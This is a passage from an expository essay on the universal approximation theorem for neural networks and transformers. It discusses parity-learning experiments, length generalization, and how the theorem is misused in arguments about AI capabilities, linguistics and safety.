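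At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. Qiao and colleagues also broke down the errors of GLM4.5-air over all 1,300 expressions:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Output cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from wrong arithmetic. On short expressions the agent sometimes only matched the single model or did worse, because an error in any round makes the answer wrong. An expression with thirty operators takes about 60 calls, and if each call were right 99.5% of the time, all of them would be right only 74% of the time.

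The experiment supports working step by step with a written record, but it is weak evidence for the theorems. The theorems only rule out a model succeeding at all lengths, and an expression with 30 operators easily fits in the window of all three models. The single models failed at lengths far shorter than those at which limited precision or diluted attention would necessarily make them fail.

### Every physical computer is finite

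One can object that these limits apply to all real machines. A laptop with fixed memory has finitely many states, so it recognises only regular languages and cannot add numbers of unlimited length either. People still call laptops Turing-complete, so it seems unfair to hold a language model to a higher standard.

The objection is correct about the definition, so "not Turing-complete" is not by itself a serious criticism of a language model. No task that anyone will ever set has unlimited length. But the amount of memory still matters. A model with a window of a million tokens carries only the text in the window from one step to the next, which is about 2 megabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has nearly 8,000 times as much. Cui and colleagues note that the number of states in an equivalent machine without a tape can grow exponentially with the space the system uses, so a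 longer window allows much more complicated tasks, even though all of them remain regular.

A laptop with a bigger disk can sort longer lists without any change to its sorting program, but a transformer's window is part of the model. Li and Wang's construction has an explicit formula for adjusting the positional encoding for a longer window, but a trained model has no such guarantee and may do badly on texts longer than those in its training, even if the software accepts them. If the model keeps its notes in files and reads only a short piece of them at each step, more storage helps without any change to the model, provided that the model handles each step correctly.

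## Training experiments: whether learning finds the approximating weights

An existence theorem promises good weights somewhere in a class of networks. A finished model has whatever weights its training produced, and those can fall short for three different reasons:

- Too few examples: many functions fit the training data equally well, and the model has learned the wrong one.
- Failed search: the data determine the target, but gradient descent never reaches weights that compute it.
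- Missing inputs: the model is accurate on the kind of input it trained on and wrong on others, such as longer texts.

More data of the same kind reliably helps only when there are too few examples. If training fails to find good weights, the remedy is a different training method. If the training data leaves out some kinds of inputs, the remedy is different data or a model design that generalizes to those inputs.

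Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, helps to tell these cases apart because small networks can compute it exactly, examples are unlimited, and a model that has learned nothing scores 50%.

### How many examples a guarantee takes

Suppose the target takes ten numbers between 0 and 1 and is either zero everywhere or zero except for one narrow spike around a point $c$:

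$$f_c(x)=\max\Big(0,\;1-10\sum_{i=1}^{10}|x_i-c_i|\Big).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so 21 units compute the spike exactly. Cells 0.2 wide divide the domain into $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ pieces, and a spike centred in a cell is zero outside that cell. With fewer examples than cells, at least one cell contains no example. A target with its spike there produces the same data as the zero target, so the training procedure returns the same network for both, and that network must miss one of them by at least ½ somewhere. With 20 inputs, 41 units are enough for the spike, but guaranteeing an error below ½ takes at least about 95 trillion examples.

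Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, worked out how many examples any training algorithm needs to guarantee a given worst-case error when the possible targets include all ReLU networks of a given architecture. The spike shows why a target that is easy to represent can still be hard to learn in this sense. The spike matters only for worst-case error because it covers about one input in 35 trillion.

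There are also limits on how fast the error can fall as the data grow. Suppose that networks with $n$ weights can approximate every target in some class with an error of order $n^{-\alpha}$. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that algorithms that learn from $m$ sampled values of the target, including stochastic gradient descent, cannot in general achieve an error of order $m^{-\alpha}$. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) describes the gap as the difference between $\alpha$ and the best exponent that $m$ examples allow.

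Trained networks do show such a gap. In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) compared them with methods based on compressed sensing, which recover a smooth function from relatively few samples. The networks did relatively poorly on functions for which approximation theory gives strong results. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable training strategy closes the gap, but it is only guaranteed to match the best existing methods.

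*Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) proves that a transformer's error approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow. The proof uses a transformer built on hyperbolic geometry, of which the ordinary transformer is a limiting case. The error bound falls like $t^{-1/(2d)}$, where $t$ is the number of input tokens and $d$ is the number of entries per token. With $d=10$, halving the bound takes $2^{20}$ times as many tokens, or about a million times. The theorem assumes that we have found the transformer with the lowest training error in the class, so it addresses a shortage of examples but not training's failure to find that transformer.

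Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, object that approximation proofs often rely on unrealistic constructions, such as weights of infinite precision that memorise the target's values. They require the approximating network to also be learnable from a reasonable number of examples. Transformers meet this requirement for Turing machines that run for at most $T$ steps, and the number of examples needed is polynomial in the number of symbols, the number of states and $\log T$. A Turing machine for parity needs few states and symbols, so a transformer that fails at parity is unlikely to be failing for lack of examples.

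### A hand-built transformer for parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that computes parity for strings of any length, with two layers, two attention heads and nine numbers per token. A marker token sits at position 0, so a string of three bits has $n=4$ positions. Each token's vector contains its position as a fraction $i/n$, and also a number that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. For the string 101, which has $k=2$ ones, the network works like this:

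1. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all positions and gives each of them the share of ones, $k/n=\tfrac24$, and the number $1/n=\tfrac14$.
2. Three ReLU units compare $k/n$ with the position's own fraction $i/n$. Only position 2 has a match, and it receives a mark of size $1/n$.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even positions. The network subtracts the second result from the first, which gives a negative number because the mark is at an even position.

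For even $n$ the final number is

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant in the attention weights. With $c=1$ and $n=4$ it is −0.095, which the output layer turns into a probability of 0.476 that the number of ones is odd. The answer is correct, but the model is barely confident. For $n=1{,}000$ the probability differs from ½ by less than one part in a million. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits and it made no mistakes. They also showed that layer normalisation can make it as confident as desired, if we leave out the small constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

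The fraction $i/n$ is unusual because it depends on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, list similar impractical features in other constructions, such as hardmax, and remove them all by adding two more layers. Their transformer has four layers, uses ordinary softmax and positional encodings that do not depend on the length, and works when tokens attend only to earlier tokens.

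They also proved that no single layer can compute parity on long strings. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has average sensitivity $n$. A function computed by one transformer layer has average sensitivity at most about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

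Some models fail in training because no suitable weights exist. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out that a transformer without positional encodings cannot compute parity, whatever its size. It fails on strings of identical tokens such as 11 and 111, just as a transformer with relative encodings and no start marker fails on "a a a". But the two-layer and four-layer constructions show that suitable weights do exist for ordinary transformers, so their failures must have another cause.

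### What training does with parity

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their hand-built network. None learned parity, even when they changed the settings. Their main setting had 16 numbers per token, which may have been slightly too few to copy the version of the hand-built network with layer normalisation. That version needs 18 because it stores every number together with its negative.

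A more informative experiment keeps the network the same and changes only the training signal. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with four layers and 512 numbers per token to compute the parity of strings of 8 to 256 bits, using three kinds of training signal. A running parity is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the answer.

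| Training signal | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | 66% at length 8, 50% at longer lengths |
| The running parity as the correct output at every position, computed in one pass | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| The running parities written out as text before the answer | 100% at every length |

The middle row shows that a network of this size can compute parity in one pass. The same network usually does not learn to do so from final answers alone, which means that training fails to find weights that exist.

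A lack of data also can't explain the result at length 8. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and training ran for at least 6,000 batches of 256 strings, so the network saw each string about 6,000 times or more. An average of 66% could mean that one run in three succeeded and the others were still guessing.

Longer training did not help when He and colleagues gave models a related task, multiplying sequences of permutations. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the product is odd if an odd number of its factors are, so determining whether the product is odd is itself a parity problem. Models trained only on whether the product was odd stayed at chance for sequences of 16 to 64 permutations, and so did models trained for 120,000 steps.

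Models trained on a third task learned part of the solution. Each input was a sequence of elements from a set of 60, and the answer was their product, which a constant-depth circuit can compute. Trained on the correct running product at every position, the models learned to narrow the answer to four candidates and then guessed, reaching 25% accuracy.

Transformers do sometimes learn parity, however. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trained them on the final answer alone at lengths from 4 to 30, and some runs succeeded, including 39 at length 25. They discarded the failed runs, so their results do not give a success rate. Chiang and Cholak note that Rumelhart and colleagues trained a feedforward network to compute parity at a fixed length in 1986.

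### Average error as a poor guide

The search is hard partly because gradient descent uses the error averaged over examples, and for parity this average contains very little information. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of 20 bits, which leaves about a million possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that is wrong about whether one bit belongs to the subset has the same average error as a guess that is wrong about all 20.

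Other methods solve the problem easily. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples nearly always determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) makes the same distinction. Learning the subset from final answers is possible if the data contain no errors, but it is hard for algorithms that use only averages over the data, so according to the paper, transformers probably can't do it. This hardness result applies only when the number of bits inside the subset and the number outside it both grow with the length of the string, so it does not cover the parity of all the bits. An architecture's initial bias toward some subsets can also affect learning.

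### Why good weights are hard to hit

Small errors in the weights can ruin the result on long strings. One weight in Chiang and Cholak's network computes the share of ones and should equal 1. If training brings it to 1.01, the network places its mark at $1.01k$ instead of $k$ for a string with $k$ ones. A string with 5 ones still gets the right answer, because the mark lands at 5.05. For 50 ones the mark lands at 50.5, halfway between an even and an odd position. For 100 ones it lands at 101, an odd position, so the answer is wrong. Chiang and Cholak found that the loss oscillates so quickly as this weight varies that gradient descent could hardly recover the right value, even from a nearby one.

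Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity has a similar problem, at least if it is much wider than it is deep. Let $T_\theta$ be a transformer whose answers are 1 and −1, and let $\Delta$ be a random change to its weights, of size $\rho$. They showed that

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb E\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big]\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n}-\eta,$$

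where $as_n$ is the average sensitivity at length $n$ and $\eta$ shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity $as_n=n$, so the right-hand side is close to 1. A model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, has a squared error of 1.

Any fixed change to the weights, however small, makes the outputs useless on average for long enough strings, but at any fixed length a small enough change does no harm. Transformers learn both "return the first bit" and majority vote well. The theorem has no consequences for functions such as these, whose average sensitivities are 1 and of order $\sqrt n$ respectively.

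In very long inputs, a single bit has little effect on the output unless something amplifies it. Layer normalisation can do this because it enlarges small vectors the most. To compute parity, a network needs more amplification or larger weights as the strings get longer. Randomly changing the weights usually destroys this amplification, which makes the network less sensitive to single bits.

The experiments agree with the theorem at short lengths. Hahn and Rofin added small random noise to the weights of trained models and measured how much the outputs changed. For parity, the change rose steadily with length from 4 to 30. For the first bit, the majority vote and the average, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. During training on parity at length 25, the change jumped when the loss fell to zero. The theorem describes the loss surface but not the path gradient descent takes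 across it, so the inference that training misses the solution because it is isolated is plausible but unproven.

The bias toward low sensitivity also affects what a model learns from few examples. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin chose random yes-or-no functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. With 128 examples, $2^{896}$ functions fit the data. The transformers learned functions with a lower average sensitivity than the true function, and the difference was larger with fewer examples. This bias helps if the target has low sensitivity and hurts otherwise, but universality holds in both cases.

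### Training with the steps written out

Writing out the running parities splits a hard function into easy steps. Each step computes a new parity from only two bits, the previous parity and the next bit of the string, so its sensitivity stays constant as the string grows. Hahn and Rofin trained a model this way and found that small changes to its weights had little effect even at lengths of around 300.

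He and colleagues' models reach 100% accuracy on parity because they write out the steps. When the researchers replaced the steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy dropped to between 49% and 51%. Models that learn to write the steps do not learn weights that compute parity in one pass, although such weights exist.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived upper bounds on the error for parity. The bound grows linearly with the input length if the model writes out the steps and exponentially if it does not. Both bounds assume an idealised learner that finds small weights that fit the data and are robust to small changes. They do not prove that writing out the steps reduces the error, because the true error without the steps could be far below its bound.

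The same paper tests whether training finds the weights that a proof constructs. Lintilhac and Shaikh hard-coded their construction for sums of small parities and compared it with trained models. The trained weights were smaller than the constructed ones and about a hundred times less sensitive to change. The researchers rarely found close matches to the construction inside small trained models. Training found different solutions for parities of up to five bits, the largest size at which they could get it to converge.

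In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, transformers trained on examples that list intermediate steps learned to compute the parity of a hidden half of the bits with 100% accuracy. They needed fewer training iterations when every example went through the hidden bits in the same order than when the order varied.

Written steps can also be a temporary training aid. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parities of 16 hidden bits. Training starts with a tree of intermediate results, each the parity of two earlier ones, and gradually replaces them with blank padding tokens, so that the network has to do the computation internally. The experiment takes 2,000 training steps. So whether a search fails can depend on how the network is trained.

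### Inputs longer than those in training

A model can fit its training data perfectly and still learn a rule that fails on other inputs. Chiang and Cholak show how this happens when the task is to return the first bit of a string. In a one-layer transformer, the marker token can give the first bit an attention score of $c$ and every other token a score of 0, so the first bit gets $e^c$ times as much weight as any other token. If $c$ is larger than the logarithm of the string's length, the first bit outweighs all the other tokens combined.

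With $c=3$ the network is right on every string of up to 20 bits. It is wrong on a string of 1,000 bits that starts with 0 and contains 520 ones, because the first bit pulls the result towards 0 by 9.5 and the rest of the string pulls it towards 1 by 19.5. Nothing in a training set of strings of up to 20 bits would push $c$ higher to prevent this error.

Trained transformers showed the same pattern. Those trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. Multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$ fixed the problem for every training length that Chiang and Cholak tried. The same change helped a translation model trained only on sentences of at most 20 tokens. On longer sentences, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4.

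Parity has been harder to extend to longer strings. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports scores between 49.9% and 52.0% on longer strings for transformers with 5 to 25 layers and between 100,000 and 10 million training steps. Neither more layers nor more of the same training improved the scores. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) found scores between 50.3% and 52.6% for every positional encoding it tested, including a new type that raised accuracy on other tasks by 12 points on average. One exception is *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023), which presents the first transformer to learn parity and keep perfect accuracy on longer strings.

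Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives a reason for the failures. If the weights differ at all from an exact solution, errors will on average appear once the strings are long enough, as they did for the weight of 1.01.

With written steps, how far a model extends depends on the task. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied problems in which a series of moves changes a state and the model writes down the state after each move. They proved that gradient descent teaches a one-layer transformer to solve short problems of this kind, so this is a theorem about training as well as about existence. They then compared two cases:

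- In the first, exactly one move leads from any state to any other, as with turns of a dial with six positions. A model trained on short problems then solves much longer ones, up to length $d^{c}$ for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, where $d$ is the longest length their setting allows.
- In the second, the moves are shuffles of several cards and the state is the position of one card. Of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, 24 take the card from position 2 to position 4. The model then extends only to a constant multiple of its training length.

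Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention. When many moves have the same effect on the state, the model learns to attend partly to irrelevant moves, and these distractions add up in longer problems. They also proved that a model can extend its range in stages. At each stage, it trains on its own solutions to problems of the length it can already solve, and can then solve problems twice as long. Eight doublings take it from length 4 to length 1,024. In their experiments, a few stages brought performance on the card task up to that on the dial task.

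Other work changes the architecture to a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and so can use more rounds for longer problems without new weights. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined small looped models that follow chains of relations in a knowledge graph, such as "the employer of the sister of". One type of model had learned a reusable step. In each round, one token held the current entity, and attention picked the next relation to apply.

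Looping alone is not enough, though. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained standard looped transformers on nested expressions of depth 1 and 2, with three positional encodings and three tasks. Their accuracy was 73–100% at depth 2 but only 10–61% at depth 3 and at most 48% at depth 10, even though the models were given the number of rounds to run.

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) attributes to Zhou and colleagues the conjecture that transformers can handle longer inputs on a task if the task has a simple enough program in RASP, a programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer. Parity complicates this conjecture because Hahn and Rofin give a simple RASP program for it that works at every length. Zhou and colleagues suggest that parity may not have a program in RASP-L, a variant of the language.

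Longer training can make transformers worse at handling texts longer than their training context. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tested transformers on such texts throughout training. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on RULER, a benchmark for long texts, but by the end of training recall had fallen to almost half its maximum. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem. The paper attributes the decline to models overfitting to the length of their training context.

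### Parity in released language models

He and colleagues also gave parity problems in plain language to four released Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt describes a coin that someone flips or leaves alone at each step, and the model has to name the side that ends up on top. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering. The table shows their accuracy on 200 problems of each length.

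| Model | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 76% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 49% | 47% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 95% | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 73% | 72% | 91% |

Four ReLU units can compute the parity of four bits exactly, so all these models are far larger than the task requires. Yet accuracy does not rise steadily with size, and the largest model did better on 16 steps than on 4. Sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, too small to explain these differences. When He and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with filler, all four models had accuracy between 44% and 56%.

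The results do not show which of the three causes is responsible. Some errors may also come from the test itself, since a model that had not finished reasoning after 2,048 tokens still had to answer. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and newer models, or the same models with a higher token limit, could score quite differently.

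## How the theorem is used in arguments about AI

Some people cite universal approximation as a reason to expect AI to do everything humans can, and others as a reason to think language models can teach us nothing about language. Both arguments usually need an extra premise, most often that training will find the right weights or that some existing model already has them.

### Any intellectual task

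Rational Animations' *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a 2025 video made with the campaign group ControlAI, extends the trend of AI progress to systems far more capable than all of humanity. At one point the narrator says that principles of computation suggest that "a sufficiently large AI model" should be able to do any intellectual task humans can do. The universal approximation theorem appeared on screen at the same time. Written out, the argument seems to be:

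1. Every intellectual task is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. For every function, some large enough neural network approximates it.
3. So a sufficiently large AI model can do every intellectual task.

If "AI model" means a network of any size with any weights, this is roughly right for continuous functions on a compact domain. But most viewers will take it to mean a model that some company could train, and the argument gives no reason to think training would find the right weights.

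One commenter objected that polynomials and sine waves have the same property, and that general capabilities depend instead on how well the learning algorithm generalises. Another pointed out that the networks in the theorem can be as large as a lookup table. Someone who worked on the video later agreed that the criticism seemed broadly correct and called the error an honest mistake, although the main scriptwriter disagreed.

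The video's conclusion may still be true, and its main evidence is the record of AI progress, which doesn't depend on the theorem. The second commenter hinted at a better theoretical argument. A ReLU network can imitate the logic gates in a computer chip. For bits $a$ and $b$, "$a$ and $b$" is $\max(0,a+b-1)$, and "not $a$" is $1-a$. Any computation that takes $T$ steps on inputs of a fixed length can be done by a circuit with on the order of $T\log T$ gates, so a network of about that size can perform the same computation. A million steps need about 20 million gates, ignoring constants, while a table for 100-bit inputs has about $10^{30}$ rows. If the brain does a task with a manageable amount of ordinary computation, a network of manageable size can do it too.

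This version assumes that what the brain does is computation of this kind. It also leaves open how anyone would find the weights. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025), which studies how networks represent algorithms, defines the "expressive potential" of an AI system as what it could do with unlimited perfect data and idealised training.

### Is there a function to approximate?

*Why machines will still not rule the world*, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, disputes the first premise. It argues that human-level general intelligence is impossible for machines, and gives three reasons why universal approximation does not refute this. The theorem does not show that training finds the weights. It covers fixed functions on compact domains, whereas people act in open and changing environments. It also assumes that the target exists as a stable mapping.

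The first point is correct. The second is weaker for language models than it sounds, because texts of limited length meet the compactness condition. Which texts are common and which answers are right do change, however. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has different correct answers in different years, so the answer is not a function of the question alone, but it becomes one if the input also includes the date and the latest news.

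Landgrebe and Smith base the third point on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over one long history differs from the average over all possible histories. One of their examples is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Expected wealth grows 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round, since $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.95$. The rule that maps the old wealth and the outcome of the gamble to the new wealth never changes, and a small network can compute it. So a process can be non-ergodic and still have a fixed function for a network to approximate. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, where the data may not reveal any stable rule. This objection is about learning, and it needs evidence about particular tasks.

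They also concede that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". This concedes too much, because approximating an arbitrary target function may require a network larger than anyone can build.

### From "exists" to "will be learned"

Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, made a more careful argument in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He said the basic question is whether some setting of a model's parameters gives a good solution, and that if one does, "it's only a matter of getting the data and training it".

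Sutskever argued that networks can represent good solutions to perception problems by using the speed of the brain rather than the universal approximation theorem. Neurons are slow, but people recognise objects in a fraction of a second. If a neuron needs about 10 milliseconds to respond, 150 milliseconds leaves time for only about 15 steps in a row. So a network with 10 or 15 layers, each with many units working in parallel, should be enough. Unlike the theorem, this argument limits the depth of the network.

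The weak point is the claim that the rest is only a matter of data and training. As the parity experiments showed, training can fail to find weights that exist, even with unlimited examples. Sutskever knew that theory did not support this step. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes him saying that the function that training minimises comes with "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever about its success". In a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he relied on experience for this step. He recalled that James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch in 2010, and combined this with the point that big networks can represent very complicated functions. The argument is then reasonable, but the evidence that training can find the right weights comes from experiments.

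Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in a 2023 interview, Acquired's *Jensen Huang*, that after the neural network AlexNet outperformed decades of work on image recognition, he concluded that researchers had "discovered a universal function approximator". He reasoned that almost all software would eventually be written this way, and that Nvidia should change how it built computers.

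Huang's business judgement was excellent, but mathematicians had proved universal approximation for neural networks in 1989. AlexNet newly showed that a large network trained on many images could work well on new ones. Huang explained the phrase as "something that learns from examples", which describes that result better. He added that many applications need only predictions, not causes, as when a shop predicts that someone who buys a hot dog will also buy ketchup. Such a prediction can fail if conditions change, for instance if the shop starts giving ketchup away.

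According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, Altman went further in a 2024 blog post, writing that people had discovered an algorithm that could "really, truly learn any distribution of data". No approximation theorem supports this claim, because it is about learning, and it is false if we take "any" literally.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example of the problem. An unknown function takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number from 0 to 18. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it return for 0? The obvious guess is 0, from the rule $f(x)=x$. But the rule

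$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

fits the observations equally well and returns 9. In total $19^{16}$ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one in 19 of them returns any given value for 0.

A universal class contains a network for each of these functions, so universality gives no reason to prefer the answer 0. That preference must come from something else, such as the architecture's biases, the training method or knowledge from other data. The more functions a class can represent, the more there is to explain when a trained network computes a sensible one.

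Altman's claim is more plausible if it is about the kinds of data people collect, which have a lot of structure. He also wrote that the algorithm keeps getting better with more computing power and data. Training results can confirm or refute that claim.

Scholars sometimes make the same jump in a single sentence. *Situated Bayes* (2025), an essay on feminist perspectives on statistics, takes the theorems to suggest that machine learning is "an intelligence that can discover all functions", and gives this as one reason for the interest in machine learning. The theorems show only that the approximations exist. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) says they cover "any function", omitting the conditions that the function be continuous and its domain compact.

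### From the class to a chatbot

Some popular accounts claim that today's models already have universal powers. Mindplex's *The Secret Superpower* explains the 2019 theorem of Yun and colleagues to a general audience and claims in its subtitle that "your AI chatbot can do literally anything". It compares the transformer to a master chef who can cook any dish from any recipe, and calls universality a superpower that "guarantees its success".

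The theorem guarantees that some transformer can approximate each function it covers. A chatbot is a single transformer, which may or may not be good at the task its user wants done.

In an online argument about whether language models are "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string likely words together without understanding them, one commenter reasoned as follows:

1. Language models are neural networks.
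2. Neural networks can approximate any function arbitrarily closely.
3. So language models can approximate any function, "given enough layers, of course".

With the qualification about layers, the conclusion is roughly true of transformers as a class. But people who call language models parrots are usually talking about existing models and how they work. The class also includes parrot-like models, such as one that just looks up the word that most often follows the current one. Universality therefore can't show whether a given model is a parrot, though it does answer the claim that no transformer could do more than repeat common word sequences.

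### Are language models scientific models?

Collins (2024), in *The simple reason LLMs are not scientific models*, by contrast uses universality to argue that large language models are not scientific theories of language. He reasons that they belong to a class that can approximate any function by adding up many generic functions, as Fourier series do, and that their internal representations are therefore arbitrary.

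*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) compares this kind of argument to the problem with epicycles, the circles on circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets around the Earth. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so we learn nothing from a good fit about why the planets move as they do.

This is a strong argument about the architecture, because we expect a theory of human language to rule some languages out, and the class of all transformers rules out almost nothing. But a trained model is only one member of that class. Its weights come from a particular training process on particular data, and we can study which of the many possible rules it learned.

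Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models on English-like text where every verb came directly after its subject. Both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it fit this text perfectly. After "the key to the cabinets", the first rule gives "is" and the second gives "are". The models preferred "is", as people do.

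Universality alone gives no reason to expect either answer. Futrell and Mahowald attribute such results to soft biases, preferences for simpler functions that make some solutions more likely without ruling out others. The results show that language can be learned in a way that many linguists had thought impossible. People may not learn it that way, though, and models see far more text than children hear.

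In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) also reject Collins's conclusion. They argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language, even if they do not reveal all its causes or mechanisms. A weather model can likewise be useful without representing every molecule in the atmosphere.

### What the theorem does support

The theorem is a good reply to the claim that no transformer could represent a certain function. For example, it refutes the view that attention can never handle ten tokens jointly because it compares tokens in pairs. The reply holds only under the theorem's usual conditions, and it fails for some variants of the architecture, such as those with relative encodings if we measure the worst-case error.

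Universality also matters for future models, because developers can respond to a chatbot's failure at a task by training a larger one with new weights. The theorem means that for any continuous target on a bounded domain, some possible successor can approximate it. This is a reason not to treat one generation's weaknesses as permanent.

The theorem would hold whether a successor arrived next year or needed more atoms than the Earth contains, so it can't be used to predict when, or whether, one will be built. It is also not a reason to prefer transformers to competing architectures, many of which are universal too. Someone who expects transformers in particular to succeed needs evidence about how efficiently they learn.

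### When one model fails

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. A researcher finds that one transformer model fails a task and concludes that transformers cannot do it. But the failure shows only that one setting of the weights gives wrong answers with the prompts the researcher tried, and a claim about the architecture has to cover every setting of the weights.

In the parity experiments, for example, a researcher who had seen only the models trained on final answers could easily have blamed the architecture.

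Linguistics has a longer history of such judgements. Futrell and Mahowald quote a 2006 paper by Chater and colleagues, which noted that neural network simulations of language learning typically used small artificial languages and often scaled poorly. In 2011 Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could ever do much better than models based on pairs of adjacent words. That same year, one of the best networks produced text such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests". By 2016 neural models had picked up some rules of grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. Larger networks, more computing power, better training methods and, later, the transformer all contributed to the progress. The failures of the 2011 networks were therefore a poor guide to the limits of neural networks, although this history does not show that those networks could have done everything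 that later models do.

If many models of different sizes fail at a task after different kinds of training, it is reasonable to expect the next similar model to fail too. But proving that the architecture cannot do the task requires an argument about all possible weights, like Luo and colleagues' argument about relative encodings.

*Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023) presents a proof that language models cannot learn semantic entailment, the relation between a statement and what follows from it, because they cannot master universal quantification, as in "every dog barks". But for texts of bounded length, the correct entailment judgements form a finite table, and some transformer reproduces it. The proof must therefore depend on what counts as learning or on texts of unlimited length, and it does not show that a model will fail on the sentences people use.

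*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that the reported failures of trained models "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations". It proves that chaining the outputs of existing models, such as Llama 4, is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. This is a fair objection to critics who blame computational limits. But the paper proves the same for models with random weights, which cannot answer even simple questions in the ordinary way, so the result is no reason to expect a trained model to succeed.

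### Claims about safety

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) argues that any universal approximator complex enough to be useful is too complex to control perfectly. One step in the argument is that a system capable of universal approximation must be able to implement functions full of catastrophic failures.

This is true of the class, which contains approximations of every continuous function, both terrible and safe, as well as a network that always outputs 0. A deployed model is one member of the class, and it isn't dangerous just because other members are. The paper also cites measurements of trained networks, which it says link more complex tasks to catastrophic failure. Such measurements could support a warning about the networks that training tends to produce, but universality adds nothing to that evidence.

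Proof that a safe network exists also gives little assurance that training will find it. Training can produce unstable networks, whose answers can change after tiny changes to the input, even when accurate and stable ones provably exist. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) argues that this happens because in some cases no algorithm can compute the accurate and stable network.

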